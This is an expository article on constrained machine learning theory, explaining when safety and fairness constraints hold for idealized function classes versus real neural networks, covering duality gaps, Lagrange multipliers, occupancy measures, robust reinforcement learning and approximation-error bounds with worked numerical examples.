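# Safety guarantees that assume idealized function classes, and whether they hold for real neural networks

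## What do these safety guarantees promise, and where are they idealized?

Constrained learning means training a machine learning model to do one task as well as possible while keeping other measured quantities, such as harm, unfairness or risk, below stated limits. Ordinary training minimizes a single average loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and constrained learning adds limits on other average losses. Statisticians have used such constraints since Neyman and Pearson's work on hypothesis tests, but a general theory of when a model fitted to a finite sample will stay within its limits on new data is recent. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) contains the theory's best-known result, which is that if a class of functions is learnable without constraints, it is also learnable with them, from about as many examples.

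The guarantees are idealized in their function class, the set of functions the learner may choose from. To get results that apply to practical training, the proofs use, as an intermediate step, a class much richer than any one network can represent. A real network covers only part of that class, training finds only some of the functions the network can represent, and the data are only a sample. Most of the theory accounts for these gaps.

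### The constrained learning problem

Write f for the model, x for an input and y for the correct answer, or whatever else is needed to score the output. The problem is

$$P^\star=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_{\mathcal D_0}[\ell_0(f(x),y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{\mathcal D_i}[\ell_i(f(x),y)]\le c_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m.$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the function class, $\ell_0$ is the loss to minimize, and each $\ell_i$ is another loss with its own limit $c_i$. Each loss may be averaged over a different data distribution $\mathcal D_i$. The constrained optimum $P^\star$ is the lowest average $\ell_0$ that any function in the class reaches while staying within every limit.

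For a chatbot, $\ell_0$ could measure unhelpfulness from 0 to 1 on everyday questions, and $\ell_1$ could measure harm from 0 to 1 on questions about weapons or self-harm. If $c_1=0.01$, a model with an average harm of 0.02 is inadmissible, however helpful it is.

The limit applies to an average, as in most of the theory. An average harm of 0.01 could mean trivial harm in every reply or the worst possible harm in one reply out of a hundred. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) add in *Everywhere Learning* that with several constraints, every limit can hold on average even though no kind of input satisfies all of them, because different kinds of input can break different limits. They study limits that must hold for almost every input, which are harder to learn from samples.

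### Multipliers and the dual problem

There is no straightforward way to push a network's weights onto the set of models that meet a harm limit, so most methods fold the limits into the objective. The Lagrangian does this by charging for each violation at a price $\mu_i\ge 0$, the multiplier (or dual variable):

$$L(f,\mu)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_0}[\ell_0(f(x),y)]+\sum_{i=1}^m \mu_i\big(\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_i}[\ell_i(f(x),y)]-c_i\big).$$

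For fixed multipliers $\mu\ge0$, a model f that minimizes the Lagrangian is a best response, and the minimum value, $d(\mu)$, is the dual function. If a model meets every limit, each term added to its loss is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian is no higher than its loss. Therefore $d(\mu)\le P^\star$ for all such $\mu$. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make this lower bound as tight as possible, $D^\star=\max_{\mu\ge0} d(\mu)$. The difference $P^\star-D^\star$ is the duality gap, and strong duality means that it is zero.

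The dual problem is attractive because $d$, as a minimum of functions linear in $\mu$, is concave however complicated the network is. Maximizing it is simple in principle. Each step finds a best response, measures how far it exceeds each limit, then raises the multipliers for the limits it exceeds and lowers them for the limits with slack. The only difficult part is finding the best response, which is ordinary training on a weighted loss.

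Nearly every theorem also requires strict feasibility, or Slater's condition, which means that some member of the class satisfies every constraint by a margin $\xi>0$. This condition keeps the multipliers finite. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that for losses between 0 and $B$, the optimal multipliers add up to at most $B/\xi$. At those multipliers, the strictly feasible model has a Lagrangian of at most $B$ minus $\xi$ times their sum. That Lagrangian is at least the best lower bound, which cannot be negative because setting every multiplier to zero already gives a bound of at least zero. For the chatbot, $B$ is 1; if some model in the class has an average harm of 0.005, the margin is 0.005 and the multiplier on harm is at most 200. The multipliers appear as factors in the error bounds, so the guarantee is weaker when a limit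 is only just attainable.

Many developers skip the dual problem and add the harm term to the loss with a fixed coefficient. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe this as the multiplier method with the multiplier's step size set to zero. The coefficient sets the trade-off between harm and helpfulness but doesn't directly set the level of harm, whereas a learned multiplier keeps adjusting in response to the stated level. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, while 15 of the same 20 numbers worked as step sizes for a learned multiplier. At the target, the learned multiplier gave 84% accuracy, against 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest. They concede that a finer grid might well have found a good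 coefficient, and that a penalty is better when the quantity is a preference with no firm threshold.

For some problems, though, no coefficient on any grid works. One example is to minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. With ε = 0.6, the solution has sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. But the penalized objective cos x + c sin x is concave on that interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. For c below 1 the minimizer is π/2, which violates the constraint. For c above 1 it is 0, which satisfies the constraint but gives cos x = 1 instead of 0.8.

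The same example has a duality gap. At the best multiplier, μ = 1, the Lagrangian equals 0.4 at both ends of the interval, so $D^\star=0.4$ while $P^\star=0.8$. Making the multiplier adaptive is therefore not enough by itself. Plain gradient updates fail to converge here, and Ramirez and colleagues recover the right answer only after damping the multiplier's movements. The theory uses an ideal function class because the gap closes over a rich enough class, under mild conditions on the data.

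### Three sources of error

Learning theory has a standard way of itemizing why a trained model falls short of the best conceivable one. The older accounts had two items, and Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a third. Let R be expected loss, $f^\star$ the best function of all, $f_{\mathcal F}$ the best in the chosen family, $f_n$ the family member with the lowest loss on n training examples, and $\tilde f_n$ what the algorithm actually returns when it stops within a tolerance ρ of that lowest loss. Then, on average over training sets,

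$$R(\tilde f_n)-R(f^\star)=\underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F})-R(f^\star)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f_n)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

Approximation error arises because the function family does not contain the ideal function. Estimation error comes from fitting a finite sample instead of the true distribution, and optimization error comes from training that stops short of the best fit.

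Bottou and Bousquet split the error this way so that they could trade its parts against each other. A larger family lowers approximation error but raises estimation error. A looser tolerance adds optimization error but shortens computation, which leaves the developer time to train on more examples. This can be worthwhile when time is the bottleneck. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which updates on one example at a time, is among the best methods at learning even though it is among the worst at minimizing the training loss.

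This tradeoff works because all three errors are measured in the same units and only their total matters. A constraint adds a separate quantity with its own limit. A chatbot slightly less helpful than the best possible one is still useful, but one that exceeds its harm limit has failed the specification. Chamon and Ribeiro similarly argue that a classifier, however accurate, serves no "fair" purpose unless it meets the fairness requirement.

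A model can also come close to the optimal Lagrangian value and still violate a constraint by a large amount. Suppose the multiplier on the harm constraint is 2. A model that exceeds the harm limit by 0.1 and gains 0.2 in helpfulness has the same Lagrangian as a model that does neither. A proof that training came within ρ of the lowest Lagrangian therefore does not rule out a violation. For this reason, *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) gives optimization error more weight in constrained learning than in ordinary learning. Methods that adjust multipliers can converge to the right value while the models they produce along the way move in and out of compliance.

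With constraints, estimation error can also persist no matter how much data the learner has. Chamon and colleagues construct a problem with just two candidate models, one with an expected loss of 1/16 and the other with 1/8. The better model meets its limits exactly. On any finite sample, noise pushes it over one limit or the other with probability one, so a learner that enforces the limits on the sample always returns the worse model. Without the constraints, averaging over enough data would find the better model. The example qualifies Chamon and Ribeiro's earlier theorem, under which enforcing the limits on the sample was enough. It also shows why strict feasibility matters, since neither model here has any margin.

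### From the ideal problem to a trained model

A typical proof first establishes a result for an ideal class of functions, then uses it to derive a guarantee for a trained network. Chamon and colleagues use the closed convex hull of the networks, which consists of every weighted average of networks and the limits of such averages.

| Problem | What changes at this step | Error that enters |
|---|---|---|
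| Constrained problem over the ideal class, $\tilde P^\star$ | Starting point | None |
| Its dual, $\tilde D^\star$ | Prices replace limits | Duality gap, zero under strong duality |
| Dual over networks, $D^\star$ | Networks replace ideal functions | Approximation error |
| Dual on samples, $\hat D^\star$ | Sample averages replace expectations | Estimation error |
| Output of an algorithm | Approximate training and finitely many price updates replace exact solutions | Optimization error |

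Analyzing the ideal class helps because it contains every network. Restricting a minimization to networks can only raise the result, so $\tilde D^\star\le D^\star\le P^\star$, where $P^\star$ now stands for the constrained optimum over networks. If strong duality holds over the ideal class, then $\tilde D^\star=\tilde P^\star$, and the networks' own duality gap is at most $P^\star-\tilde P^\star$, the amount by which the restriction to networks worsens the constrained optimum. This reduces a hard question about nonconvex duality to one about how well networks approximate ideal functions. The parametrization gap, ν, measures this as the largest distance from any member of the ideal class to the nearest function the network can represent. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) uses the same approach for constraints that require an exact value, such as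 equal rates of positive decisions across groups.

The order of the steps matters. Replacing expectations with samples before replacing ideal functions with networks would require learning over the ideal class from data, and that class is generally too rich to be learnable. Starting from networks and taking the dual directly leaves a nonconvex problem, and there is no reason to expect its duality gap to be zero. *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020), an early short treatment, already switches to networks before samples and gives a separate bound for each switch, but only for convex losses.

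Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, argue that these guarantees place conflicting requirements on the function class. Strong duality without convexity needs a class large enough to contain functions of arbitrary complexity, whereas learning from samples needs a class of limited complexity. Earlier work used one class of limited complexity for both purposes, which they believe is why its bounds contain a constant that no amount of data removes.

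The last row of the table omits a step. The algorithm of Chamon and colleagues alternates between training the network until its sample Lagrangian is within ρ of the minimum and changing each constraint's multiplier in proportion to the measured violation. By their theorem, the Lagrangian at the final model and multipliers is close to $P^\star$. They state that this does not show the final model to be near-optimal or even approximately feasible. Getting from good multipliers to a model that satisfies the constraints is a separate problem, called primal recovery.

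### What counts as having learned

The formal promise is a variant of a classical definition. A function class is PAC learnable (probably approximately correct) if there is an algorithm that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and every data distribution, returns from a sufficiently large sample a model whose expected loss is at most ε above the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The required sample size may depend on ε and δ. Chamon and Ribeiro's constrained version, PACC, measures the loss against the constrained optimum and asks in addition that the same model satisfy

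$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_i}[\ell_i(f(x),y)]\le c_i+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i.$$

For networks, the theorems guarantee only near-PACC learnability, which is weaker. The model's loss may now exceed the constrained optimum by $\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is a fixed tolerance that reflects approximation error and does not shrink as data accumulate. The tolerance on the constraints is still $\varepsilon$, so on paper the network's approximation error weakens the guarantee on performance but not the one on safety. If $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.05 and there are enough data for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the chatbot may be up to 0.051 less helpful than the best admissible model, but its average harm may not exceed 0.011. If $\varepsilon_0$ is as large as the loss can get, a model can meet the definition however unhelpful it is, but its harm is still limited.

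That division rests on assumptions. Chamon and colleagues require a network that satisfies every limit by more than a margin proportional to ν, and a coarse class of networks may not contain one. Rahimi and colleagues object to the phrase "every data distribution" because the required sample size depends on the margin of strict feasibility, which depends on the data, so no single sample size works for all distributions. They also use "near-PACC" for guarantees that allow some leftover constraint violation, which the original definition rules out, so the term does not mean the same thing in every paper. The central theorem of Chamon and colleagues shows only that, at the optimal multipliers for the sample, at least one best response approximately satisfies the constraints. Other best responses may not, and the theorem does not determine which one training will find.

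## Why does an unlimited function class make constraints tractable, and when does it fail to?

A duality gap appears when a class of models lacks some compromise between the models it contains. The smallest example has two policies, which are rules that give a probability to each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes. Policy A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while policy B has a reward and cost of 0. If the cost may not exceed 0.5, only B is allowed, so the constrained optimum is a reward of 0.

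Because the aim is now to maximize a reward, the signs from the previous section flip: the Lagrangian subtracts the priced violation from the reward, and the dual problem looks for the lowest upper bound on the optimum. A's Lagrangian is 1 − μ(1 − 0.5) and B's is 0 − μ(0 − 0.5), so

$$d(\mu)=\max\{1-0.5\mu,\ 0.5\mu\}.$$

The two terms cross at μ = 1, where d reaches its minimum of 0.5. The duality gap is therefore 0.5. B satisfies the limit with a margin of 0.5, so strict feasibility does not prevent the gap.

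If the system instead follows A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected reward and expected cost are both q. The best q that satisfies the constraint is 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 0.5. This raises the constrained optimum to the dual value and closes the gap. The dual value doesn't change, because a mixture's Lagrangian is a weighted average of A's and B's and so never exceeds the larger of the two.

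More generally, each model in a class can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its objective and constraint values. By a classical result that Barthakur and Chamon build on, the dual value of a feasible problem is the best objective subject to the constraints when all weighted averages of these points, and the limits of such averages, count as achievable. The dual problem therefore solves the constrained problem for an imaginary class that achieves all these averages, and the duality gap is the difference between the best objectives of the imaginary and real classes. To prove strong duality, one shows that the real class already contains a model for each average. The proofs for policies and supervised models differ in how they obtain that model.

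### Reinforcement learning: averaging where the agent spends its time

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, consider an agent that moves from state to state over an endless series of steps. At each step t it collects a main reward $r_0$ and further rewards $r_1,\dots,r_m$ that encode its requirements. The value of a policy π for reward i is

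$$V_i(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The agent must maximize $V_0$ while keeping each $V_i$ at or above a floor $c_i$. A limit on cost fits this form if the cost counts as a negative reward. Their theorem is that if all rewards are bounded and some policy clears every floor with room to spare, the duality gap over the class of all policies is zero.

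Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not prove this, because it does not average their values. A two-state system from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, makes the problem concrete. The agent starts in a home state, where it can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave succeeds half the time, and from the away state the agent always returns home on the next step. Each step at home earns 1 unit of the main reward, and each step away earns 1 unit of the reward that has a floor. With γ = 0.5 and a probability q of trying to leave at each step at home,

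$$V_0=\frac{1}{0.5+0.125q},\qquad V_1=\frac{0.25q}{0.5+0.125q}.$$

Never trying to leave gives values of 2 and 0, while always trying gives 1.6 and 0.4. The midpoint is 1.8 and 0.2. Trying with probability q = 0.5 gives 1.78 and 0.22 instead, but q = 4/9 does give the midpoint.

One can find that number by averaging where the agent spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action:

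$$\omega_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Each value is a weighted sum of these shares, $(1-\gamma)V_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}r_i(s,a)\,\omega_\pi(s,a)$, with integrals in place of sums when states are continuous. So if one occupancy measure is the average of two others, its values are the averages of theirs. In the example, a policy that never tries to leave has a share of 1 on staying at home. A policy that always tries has 0.8 on trying to leave and 0.2 on being away. The average of the two has 0.5 on staying, 0.4 on trying to leave and 0.1 on being away. The total share at home is 0.9, and trying to leave makes up 0.4 of that 0.9, or 4/9.

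The proof needs every such average to be the occupancy measure of some policy. Paternain and colleagues take this from earlier work, which shows that the set of all occupancy measures is convex. When there are finitely many states, the reason is a bookkeeping identity. The time an agent spends in a state must match the times it starts there plus the times it arrives there:

$$\sum_a\omega(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\omega(s,a).$$

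Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Every occupancy measure satisfies this identity, and any nonnegative ω that satisfies it is the occupancy measure of the policy that takes action a in state s with probability ω(s,a) divided by the sum of ω(s,a′) over all actions a′. The identity is linear in ω, so an average of two solutions is also a solution. This argument requires P to be fixed and fails when P is uncertain.

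Let P(ξ) be the highest main value attainable when each floor $c_i$ rises by $\xi_i$, which Paternain and colleagues call the perturbation function. Take two sets of floors and an optimal policy for each. Averaging the occupancy measures of these two policies gives a policy that meets the averaged floors and earns the two policies' average reward. The best policy for the averaged floors does at least as well, so P is concave.

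A concave function has, at any interior point of its domain, a straight line (a plane, if there are several constraints) that touches it there and never passes below it. Let the slopes of the line that touches P at ξ = 0 be $-\mu_i$. Any policy π attains floors raised by exactly $\xi_i=V_i(\pi)-c_i$, so

$$V_0(\pi)\le P(\xi)\le P(0)-\sum_i\mu_i\big(V_i(\pi)-c_i\big).$$

Moving the sum to the left side shows that no policy's Lagrangian exceeds P(0), the constrained optimum. The dual value is therefore at most P(0), and since it is always at least P(0), the two are equal. Strict feasibility places ξ = 0 in the interior of the domain rather than at the edge, where the only touching line might be vertical, with an infinite multiplier.

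In the two-policy example, with only A and B available, the best reward is 0 while the cost limit is below 1 and jumps to 1 when the limit reaches 1. The lowest straight line above that step runs diagonally from one policy to the other. Its height at a cost limit of 0.5 is 0.5, which is the dual value. With mixtures available, the best reward equals the cost limit, so the diagonal touches the best reward everywhere.

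A best response again comes from ordinary training, here on the single reward $r_0+\sum_i\mu_i r_i$. Paternain and colleagues add that, because there is no duality gap, fixed weights and explicit floors give the same set of best trade-offs, although there is no simple rule for converting a floor into a weight. In the two-policy example, A, B and every mixture of them have the same Lagrangian value at μ = 1, so knowing the right multiplier does not identify which of these policies solves the constrained problem, and primal recovery is still needed.

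They also say that the theorem does not yet provide a practical method, because computing each best response requires optimizing over all possible policies, which is generally intractable.

### Supervised learning: patching functions together

A supervised model normally gives one output for each input, so it has no action probabilities to adjust, but these aren't needed when the losses are convex. The average of two functions then has a loss no higher than the average of their losses, and strong duality follows from classical theory for any convex class that contains a strictly feasible function. But many requirements involve nonconvex losses. For instance, the share of applicants a classifier rejects jumps whenever a score crosses the decision threshold, so averaging the scores of two classifiers may leave that share unchanged or change it a lot.

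The trigonometric example from the previous section is of this kind. Minimizing cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.6, for x between 0 and π/2, gave an optimum of 0.8 and a dual value of 0.4. Suppose x is the output f(z) of a model whose input z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the objective and the limit apply to the averages of cos f(z) and sin f(z). If f must be constant, the problem is the same as before and the gap remains, even though the constant functions form a convex class. If f can be any function, it can output π/2 when z is below 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The average sine is then 0.6, the average cosine is 0.4, and the optimum equals the dual value.

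The general theorem of Chamon and colleagues rests on the same trick. Besides strict feasibility, it has two conditions for classification with nonconvex losses:

- The data are non-atomic. Within each label, any set of inputs with positive probability contains a smaller set that also has positive probability. No single input may carry a positive share of the data.
- The function class is decomposable. For any two functions in the class and any region of inputs, the function that equals one of them on the region and the other one elsewhere is also in the class.

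To see how these give a compromise, take two functions φ and φ′ and a weight α between 0 and 1. For any region of inputs, list the region's contribution to each expected loss, separately for each function and label. With two labels, an objective and one constraint, the list has eight numbers. These are all zero for the empty region and equal the full losses for the whole input space. If the data are non-atomic, the set of lists from all regions is convex by Lyapunov's convexity theorem. Some region therefore contributes exactly a fraction α of each of the eight full losses, and the rest of the input space contributes the remaining 1 − α.

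The patched function equals φ on that region and φ′ elsewhere. Its objective is α times that of φ plus (1 − α) times that of φ′, and the same holds for every constraint. Since the class is decomposable, it contains this function, so it can achieve any weighted average of two functions' losses. Much as in the proof for policies, the multipliers then come from a plane that touches the set of achievable losses at the constrained optimum, and strict feasibility rules out a vertical plane.

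Lyapunov's theorem applies to finite lists of numbers, so continuous labels were hard to handle. Chamon and colleagues divided the range of labels into ever finer slices, which required the extra assumption that the losses and the data vary smoothly with the label. Barthakur and Chamon later removed that assumption by adding up the losses over all labels before choosing the region. The list then has two entries for each loss, however many labels there are.

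Earlier work on fair classification closed the gap by training a probability distribution over models and drawing one at random, which is the supervised version of mixing A and B. Chamon and colleagues stress that in their result strong duality holds without this randomization, since the variety of the inputs has the same effect as the random draw.

If the inputs are not varied enough, the duality gap returns. In the trigonometric example, suppose there are n equally likely inputs and f can be any function of them. The optimum is 0.8 with one input, 0.49 with two, and 0.404 with 101, while the dual value stays at 0.4. The gap is never more than 0.42/n, so in this example it is small when each atom (an input with positive probability) is small. However, a finite training set consists entirely of atoms, so the theorem applies to the underlying distribution and not to the sample. Text prompts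 are also discrete, and for language models a closed-form optimum over randomized responses replaces the patching argument.

### How strong a demand is decomposability?

The condition on the function class is strong, although Chamon and colleagues describe their conditions as mild. That description seems fair for the data in many applications. If a class contains the constant functions 0 and 1, patching them together on arbitrary regions produces every possible yes-or-no function of the input, so the class can fit any labels on any number of examples. Its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, is infinite, so the class is too rich to learn from data.

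Sets of networks are never decomposable in this sense, because a network's output normally changes continuously with its input and a patched function can jump. The proof of Chamon and colleagues requires only that the closed convex hull of the networks be decomposable, but even that can fail for networks of one fixed size. Another step of the proof assumes that the set of weights is compact, and therefore bounded. With bounded weights and standard activation functions, all the networks share a limit on how steeply their output can change, and so do their weighted averages and the limits of those averages. A function patched together from two different constants on a connected region of inputs breaks that limit because it jumps. Taken literally, the condition for nonconvex losses therefore excludes many of the networks the theorem is meant for. It becomes plausible only if the network can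 grow, since large enough networks can approximate jumps as closely as one likes.

Barthakur and Chamon avoid this difficulty by stating the requirement differently. They assume that the networks sit inside some decomposable class, such as all functions with a finite average square, rather than building the ideal class out of the networks. They also assume that a network comes within a distance ν of one optimal function in that class. This is an improvement because the network has to approximate only one good solution instead of every function, but that solution may itself be a patchwork that is hard for a network to match closely.

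Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that a suitable region exists but doesn't say where it is, and nothing in the proof ties the region to what the inputs mean. In the chatbot example, where average harm is limited to 0.01, suppose one model answers every dangerous question with an average harm of 0.02 and another refuses them all. The compromise that closes the gap may be a model that answers on a region containing half of the harm and refuses elsewhere. This model satisfies the constraint as stated, but it may treat two nearly identical questions in opposite ways, and where it answers, it is exactly as harmful as the model that violates the limit.

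### Deterministic policies

An engineer may want a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, because it is easier to test. In the two-state system, this leaves only two distinct behaviors, never trying to leave and always trying. If the floor on the away reward is 0.2, only always trying meets it, with a main value of 1.6. The dual value is 1.8, so the gap is 0.2. A larger network does not close this gap if its output is a single action, because the class already contains every deterministic policy.

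The gap closes if a single fair coin toss, made before the agent starts, decides which of the two deterministic policies it follows throughout. The expected values are 1.8 and 0.2, the same as for the policy that tries to leave with probability 4/9 at each step. But these are now averages over deployments, and half of the agents never leave home and earn none of the reward that has a required minimum. In the two-policy example, half of the deployed systems would have a cost of 1, twice the limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the limit is meant for the average across all systems or for each one.

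Determinism is less of a limitation when situations rarely repeat exactly. For single-step decisions, a deterministic policy is a function from inputs to actions, and the patching argument applies. If requests vary continuously, the system can mix two ways of handling them, A and B, without randomness by using A on half of the requests and B on the other half. The two-state system can't do this because every visit to the home state looks the same.

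### Uncertain environments

Robust reinforcement learning allows for an environment that differs from the one used in training. The policy must meet its floors in the worst environment within an uncertainty set while maximizing its worst-case main reward. Ma and colleagues proved that strong duality can fail in this setting, even over all randomized policies.

Their counterexample is the two-state system with one change. When the agent tries to leave, it remains at home with a probability p that is unknown but lies within a given range. Let that range be 0.25 to 0.75. The worst case for the home reward is p = 0.25, because the agent then leaves most often. For the away reward it is p = 0.75. The worst-case values are therefore

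$$V_0=\frac{1}{0.5+0.1875q},\qquad V_1=\frac{0.125q}{0.5+0.0625q},$$

and each comes from a different environment.

| Policy | Home and away values, p = 0.5 | Worst-case home and away values, p from 0.25 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Never try to leave | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Always try to leave | 1.6 and 0.4 | 1.455 and 0.222 |
| Average of these two results | 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.727 and 0.111 |
| Best policy with that away value | 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.700 and 0.111 |

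A policy can achieve the average exactly if p is known, but not otherwise. To keep the worst-case home value at 1.727, the agent may try to leave with a probability of at most 8/19 (0.421). To guarantee a worst-case away value of 1/9, it must try with a probability of at least 8/17 (0.471). Each probability correctly averages the two occupancy measures in one environment, but the policy has to use the same probability in both. With a floor of 1/9, the optimum is 1.700 and the dual value is 1.727, so the gap is 3/110, or about 0.027.

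Ma and colleagues illustrate their formulas with a floor of 1, which no policy can meet because the worst-case away value never exceeds 2/9. The floor of 1/9 can be met, so strong duality does fail there, though the gap is only 1.6% of the optimum. Whatever the discount factor and the range of p, the gap in this two-state system stays below 9% of the highest possible home value. The example shows that strong duality does not always hold for robust problems, but it does not show that large gaps are common. Ma and colleagues also note that a method based on multipliers could still reach the best policy when the gap is positive.

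A lottery helps here too. Choosing at the start, with equal chances, between never trying and always trying achieves 1.727 and 1/9. Ma and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality for robust problems in 2024 by allowing such lotteries over deterministic policies. They object that this changes the problem, because the usual definition has the agent follow one randomized policy. The objection seems right where each deployed system has to meet the floor, since half of the agents in this lottery earn no away reward.

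Ma and colleagues propose an alternative that avoids duality and so needs no multipliers. At each step, their algorithm checks the worst-case values and improves a violated constraint if there is one, or the main reward otherwise. After T steps, the shortfall in reward and the violation of the constraints are both of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. They added this last term after a reviewer discussion exposed an error in an earlier proof. At least in the current analysis, more training does not remove the term, so avoiding duality has a drawback that worsens as uncertainty grows.

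### Equality constraints

Patching works well for constraints that fix an exact value, such as demographic parity (equal rates of positive decisions across groups), because the losses of a patched function are exact weighted averages. If two functions both meet a target, so does any patch that averages their losses in fixed proportions. Barthakur and Chamon accordingly prove strong duality for equality constraints over a decomposable class with non-atomic data. The multiplier of an equality constraint may be negative, since a model can miss the target in either direction.

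Strict feasibility cannot hold for equality constraints, because no model can satisfy an equality with a margin. Barthakur and Chamon instead assume that the set of attainable constraint values contains a small ball around zero, both for the true distribution and for the sample. This means that the networks can miss their targets slightly in every direction. If all the constraints are inequalities, the assumption reduces to the usual strict feasibility.

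The condition is easy to violate. Suppose two groups make up a whole population, and each group's rate of positive decisions must equal the overall rate. If one group is above the overall rate, the other must be below it, so the two rates can never both be too high. The condition therefore fails until one of the two constraints, which is redundant, is removed. A requirement that a mean squared error be exactly zero always violates the condition, because the error can't be negative and so zero is at the edge of the attainable values.

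Barthakur and Chamon use constraints of that second kind to train networks that solve differential equations, so their theorem as stated does not cover this application. The method still worked on a problem about a quantity carried along by a flow, where its average error was 0.62%, compared with 2.46% for the standard approach with fixed weights. When the flow was faster, both did badly, with errors of 31% and 56%, and the results varied widely between runs.

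Rewriting an equality as an inequality does not avoid the extra condition. Requiring the square of the constraint value to be at most zero leaves the set of admissible models unchanged, but no model satisfies the new constraint strictly, so the existing theorems no longer apply. Requiring the value to lie between −ε and ε, with ε = 0, gives the same dual problem as the equality and again leaves no margin. A positive ε restores the margin but changes the problem, and a very small one can make the problem numerically unstable.

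In practice, a small tolerance can work well. Barthakur and Chamon trained classifiers for demographic parity on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, over ten random splits. With ε = 0.0001, the differences between groups were comparable to those under the exact equality, and the final multipliers were indistinguishable. With ε = 0.01, the differences between groups were noticeably larger. The case for exact equalities is thus partly that the developer doesn't have to choose a tolerance.

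Equality constraints are harder to handle than inequalities when a network replaces the ideal function class. With an inequality, one can tighten the limit slightly, so that a network that approximates the ideal function closely enough still meets the original limit. An equality has no stricter version, so a network close to an ideal solution generally misses the target by a little. Barthakur and Chamon correct for this by moving from networks that nearly satisfy the equalities to ones that satisfy them exactly. Their error bound therefore includes the largest distance, measured in the network's weights, that this correction might require. It also includes the sensitivity of the network's output to its weights, which does not appear in the bounds for inequalities. If relaxing the targets slightly admits networks with very different weights, the correction can be large even when the network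 approximates the ideal function well.

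## How much is lost when the class is only nearly unlimited?

*Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that strong duality generally fails for a class of network policies. The theorems therefore bound the loss by a multiple of the parametrization gap ν. That multiple can be very large, and it grows when the constraints are hard to meet and, in reinforcement learning, when the agent has to plan far ahead.

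### The supervised bound

Chamon and colleagues measure ν by average outputs. For every function φ in the ideal class, there must be a network f with

$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_i}\big[|\phi(x)-f(x)|\big]\le\nu\quad\text{for every data distribution }\mathcal D_i.$$

They also assume that each loss changes by at most M times the change in the output, so replacing φ with f changes every expected loss by at most Mν.

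A network close to the best ideal function may still break the limits, because that function may meet them exactly. The proof therefore lowers every limit by Mν, takes the best ideal function under these stricter limits, and replaces it with the nearest network. Each of the network's losses, including its main loss, is at most Mν above that function's, so the network meets the original limits.

What remains is the cost of the stricter limits. Multipliers are prices, so lowering every limit by Mν raises the ideal optimum by at most Mν times the sum of the multipliers in the stricter problem, written $\|\mu_\nu\|_1$. The constrained optimum over networks, $P^\star$, is therefore at most $(1+\|\mu_\nu\|_1)M\nu$ above the ideal optimum. The networks' dual value $D^\star$ lies between the two, so

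$$P^\star-D^\star\le(1+\|\mu_\nu\|_1)\,M\nu.$$

Working from samples adds an estimation error ζ. The full bound is

$$|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\le(1+\Delta)(M\nu+\zeta),$$

where $\hat D^\star$ is the dual value on the sample. Δ is the largest of three sums of multipliers: one for the networks on the true distribution, one for the networks on the sample, and one for the ideal class under the stricter limits. More data reduces ζ, and a larger network reduces ν at the usual cost in data. Chamon and colleagues add that Δ magnifies both errors, so a developer with little data may do better with looser limits as well as a smaller network.

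M can also be a problem because no finite M exists for a requirement that jumps, such as a limit on the share of applicants rejected. Chamon and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve in their fairness experiment. A steeper curve follows the true share more closely, but its larger M weakens the bound.

### How tight limits weaken the bound

In the chatbot example, some network meets the harm limit of 0.01 with a margin of 0.005, so the multiplier is at most 1/0.005 = 200. Lowering the limit by Mν reduces this margin, so the approximation error enters the bound twice.

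| Mν | Margin left under the stricter limit | Multiplier at most | Loss of helpfulness at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0049 | 204 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 250 | 0.25 |
| 0.002 | 0.003 | 333 | 0.67 |
| 0.004 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 4 (no information) |
| 0.005 | 0 | No limit | No bound |

An approximation error of 0.001 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is a tenth of the harm limit, and here it could reduce helpfulness by a quarter of its range.

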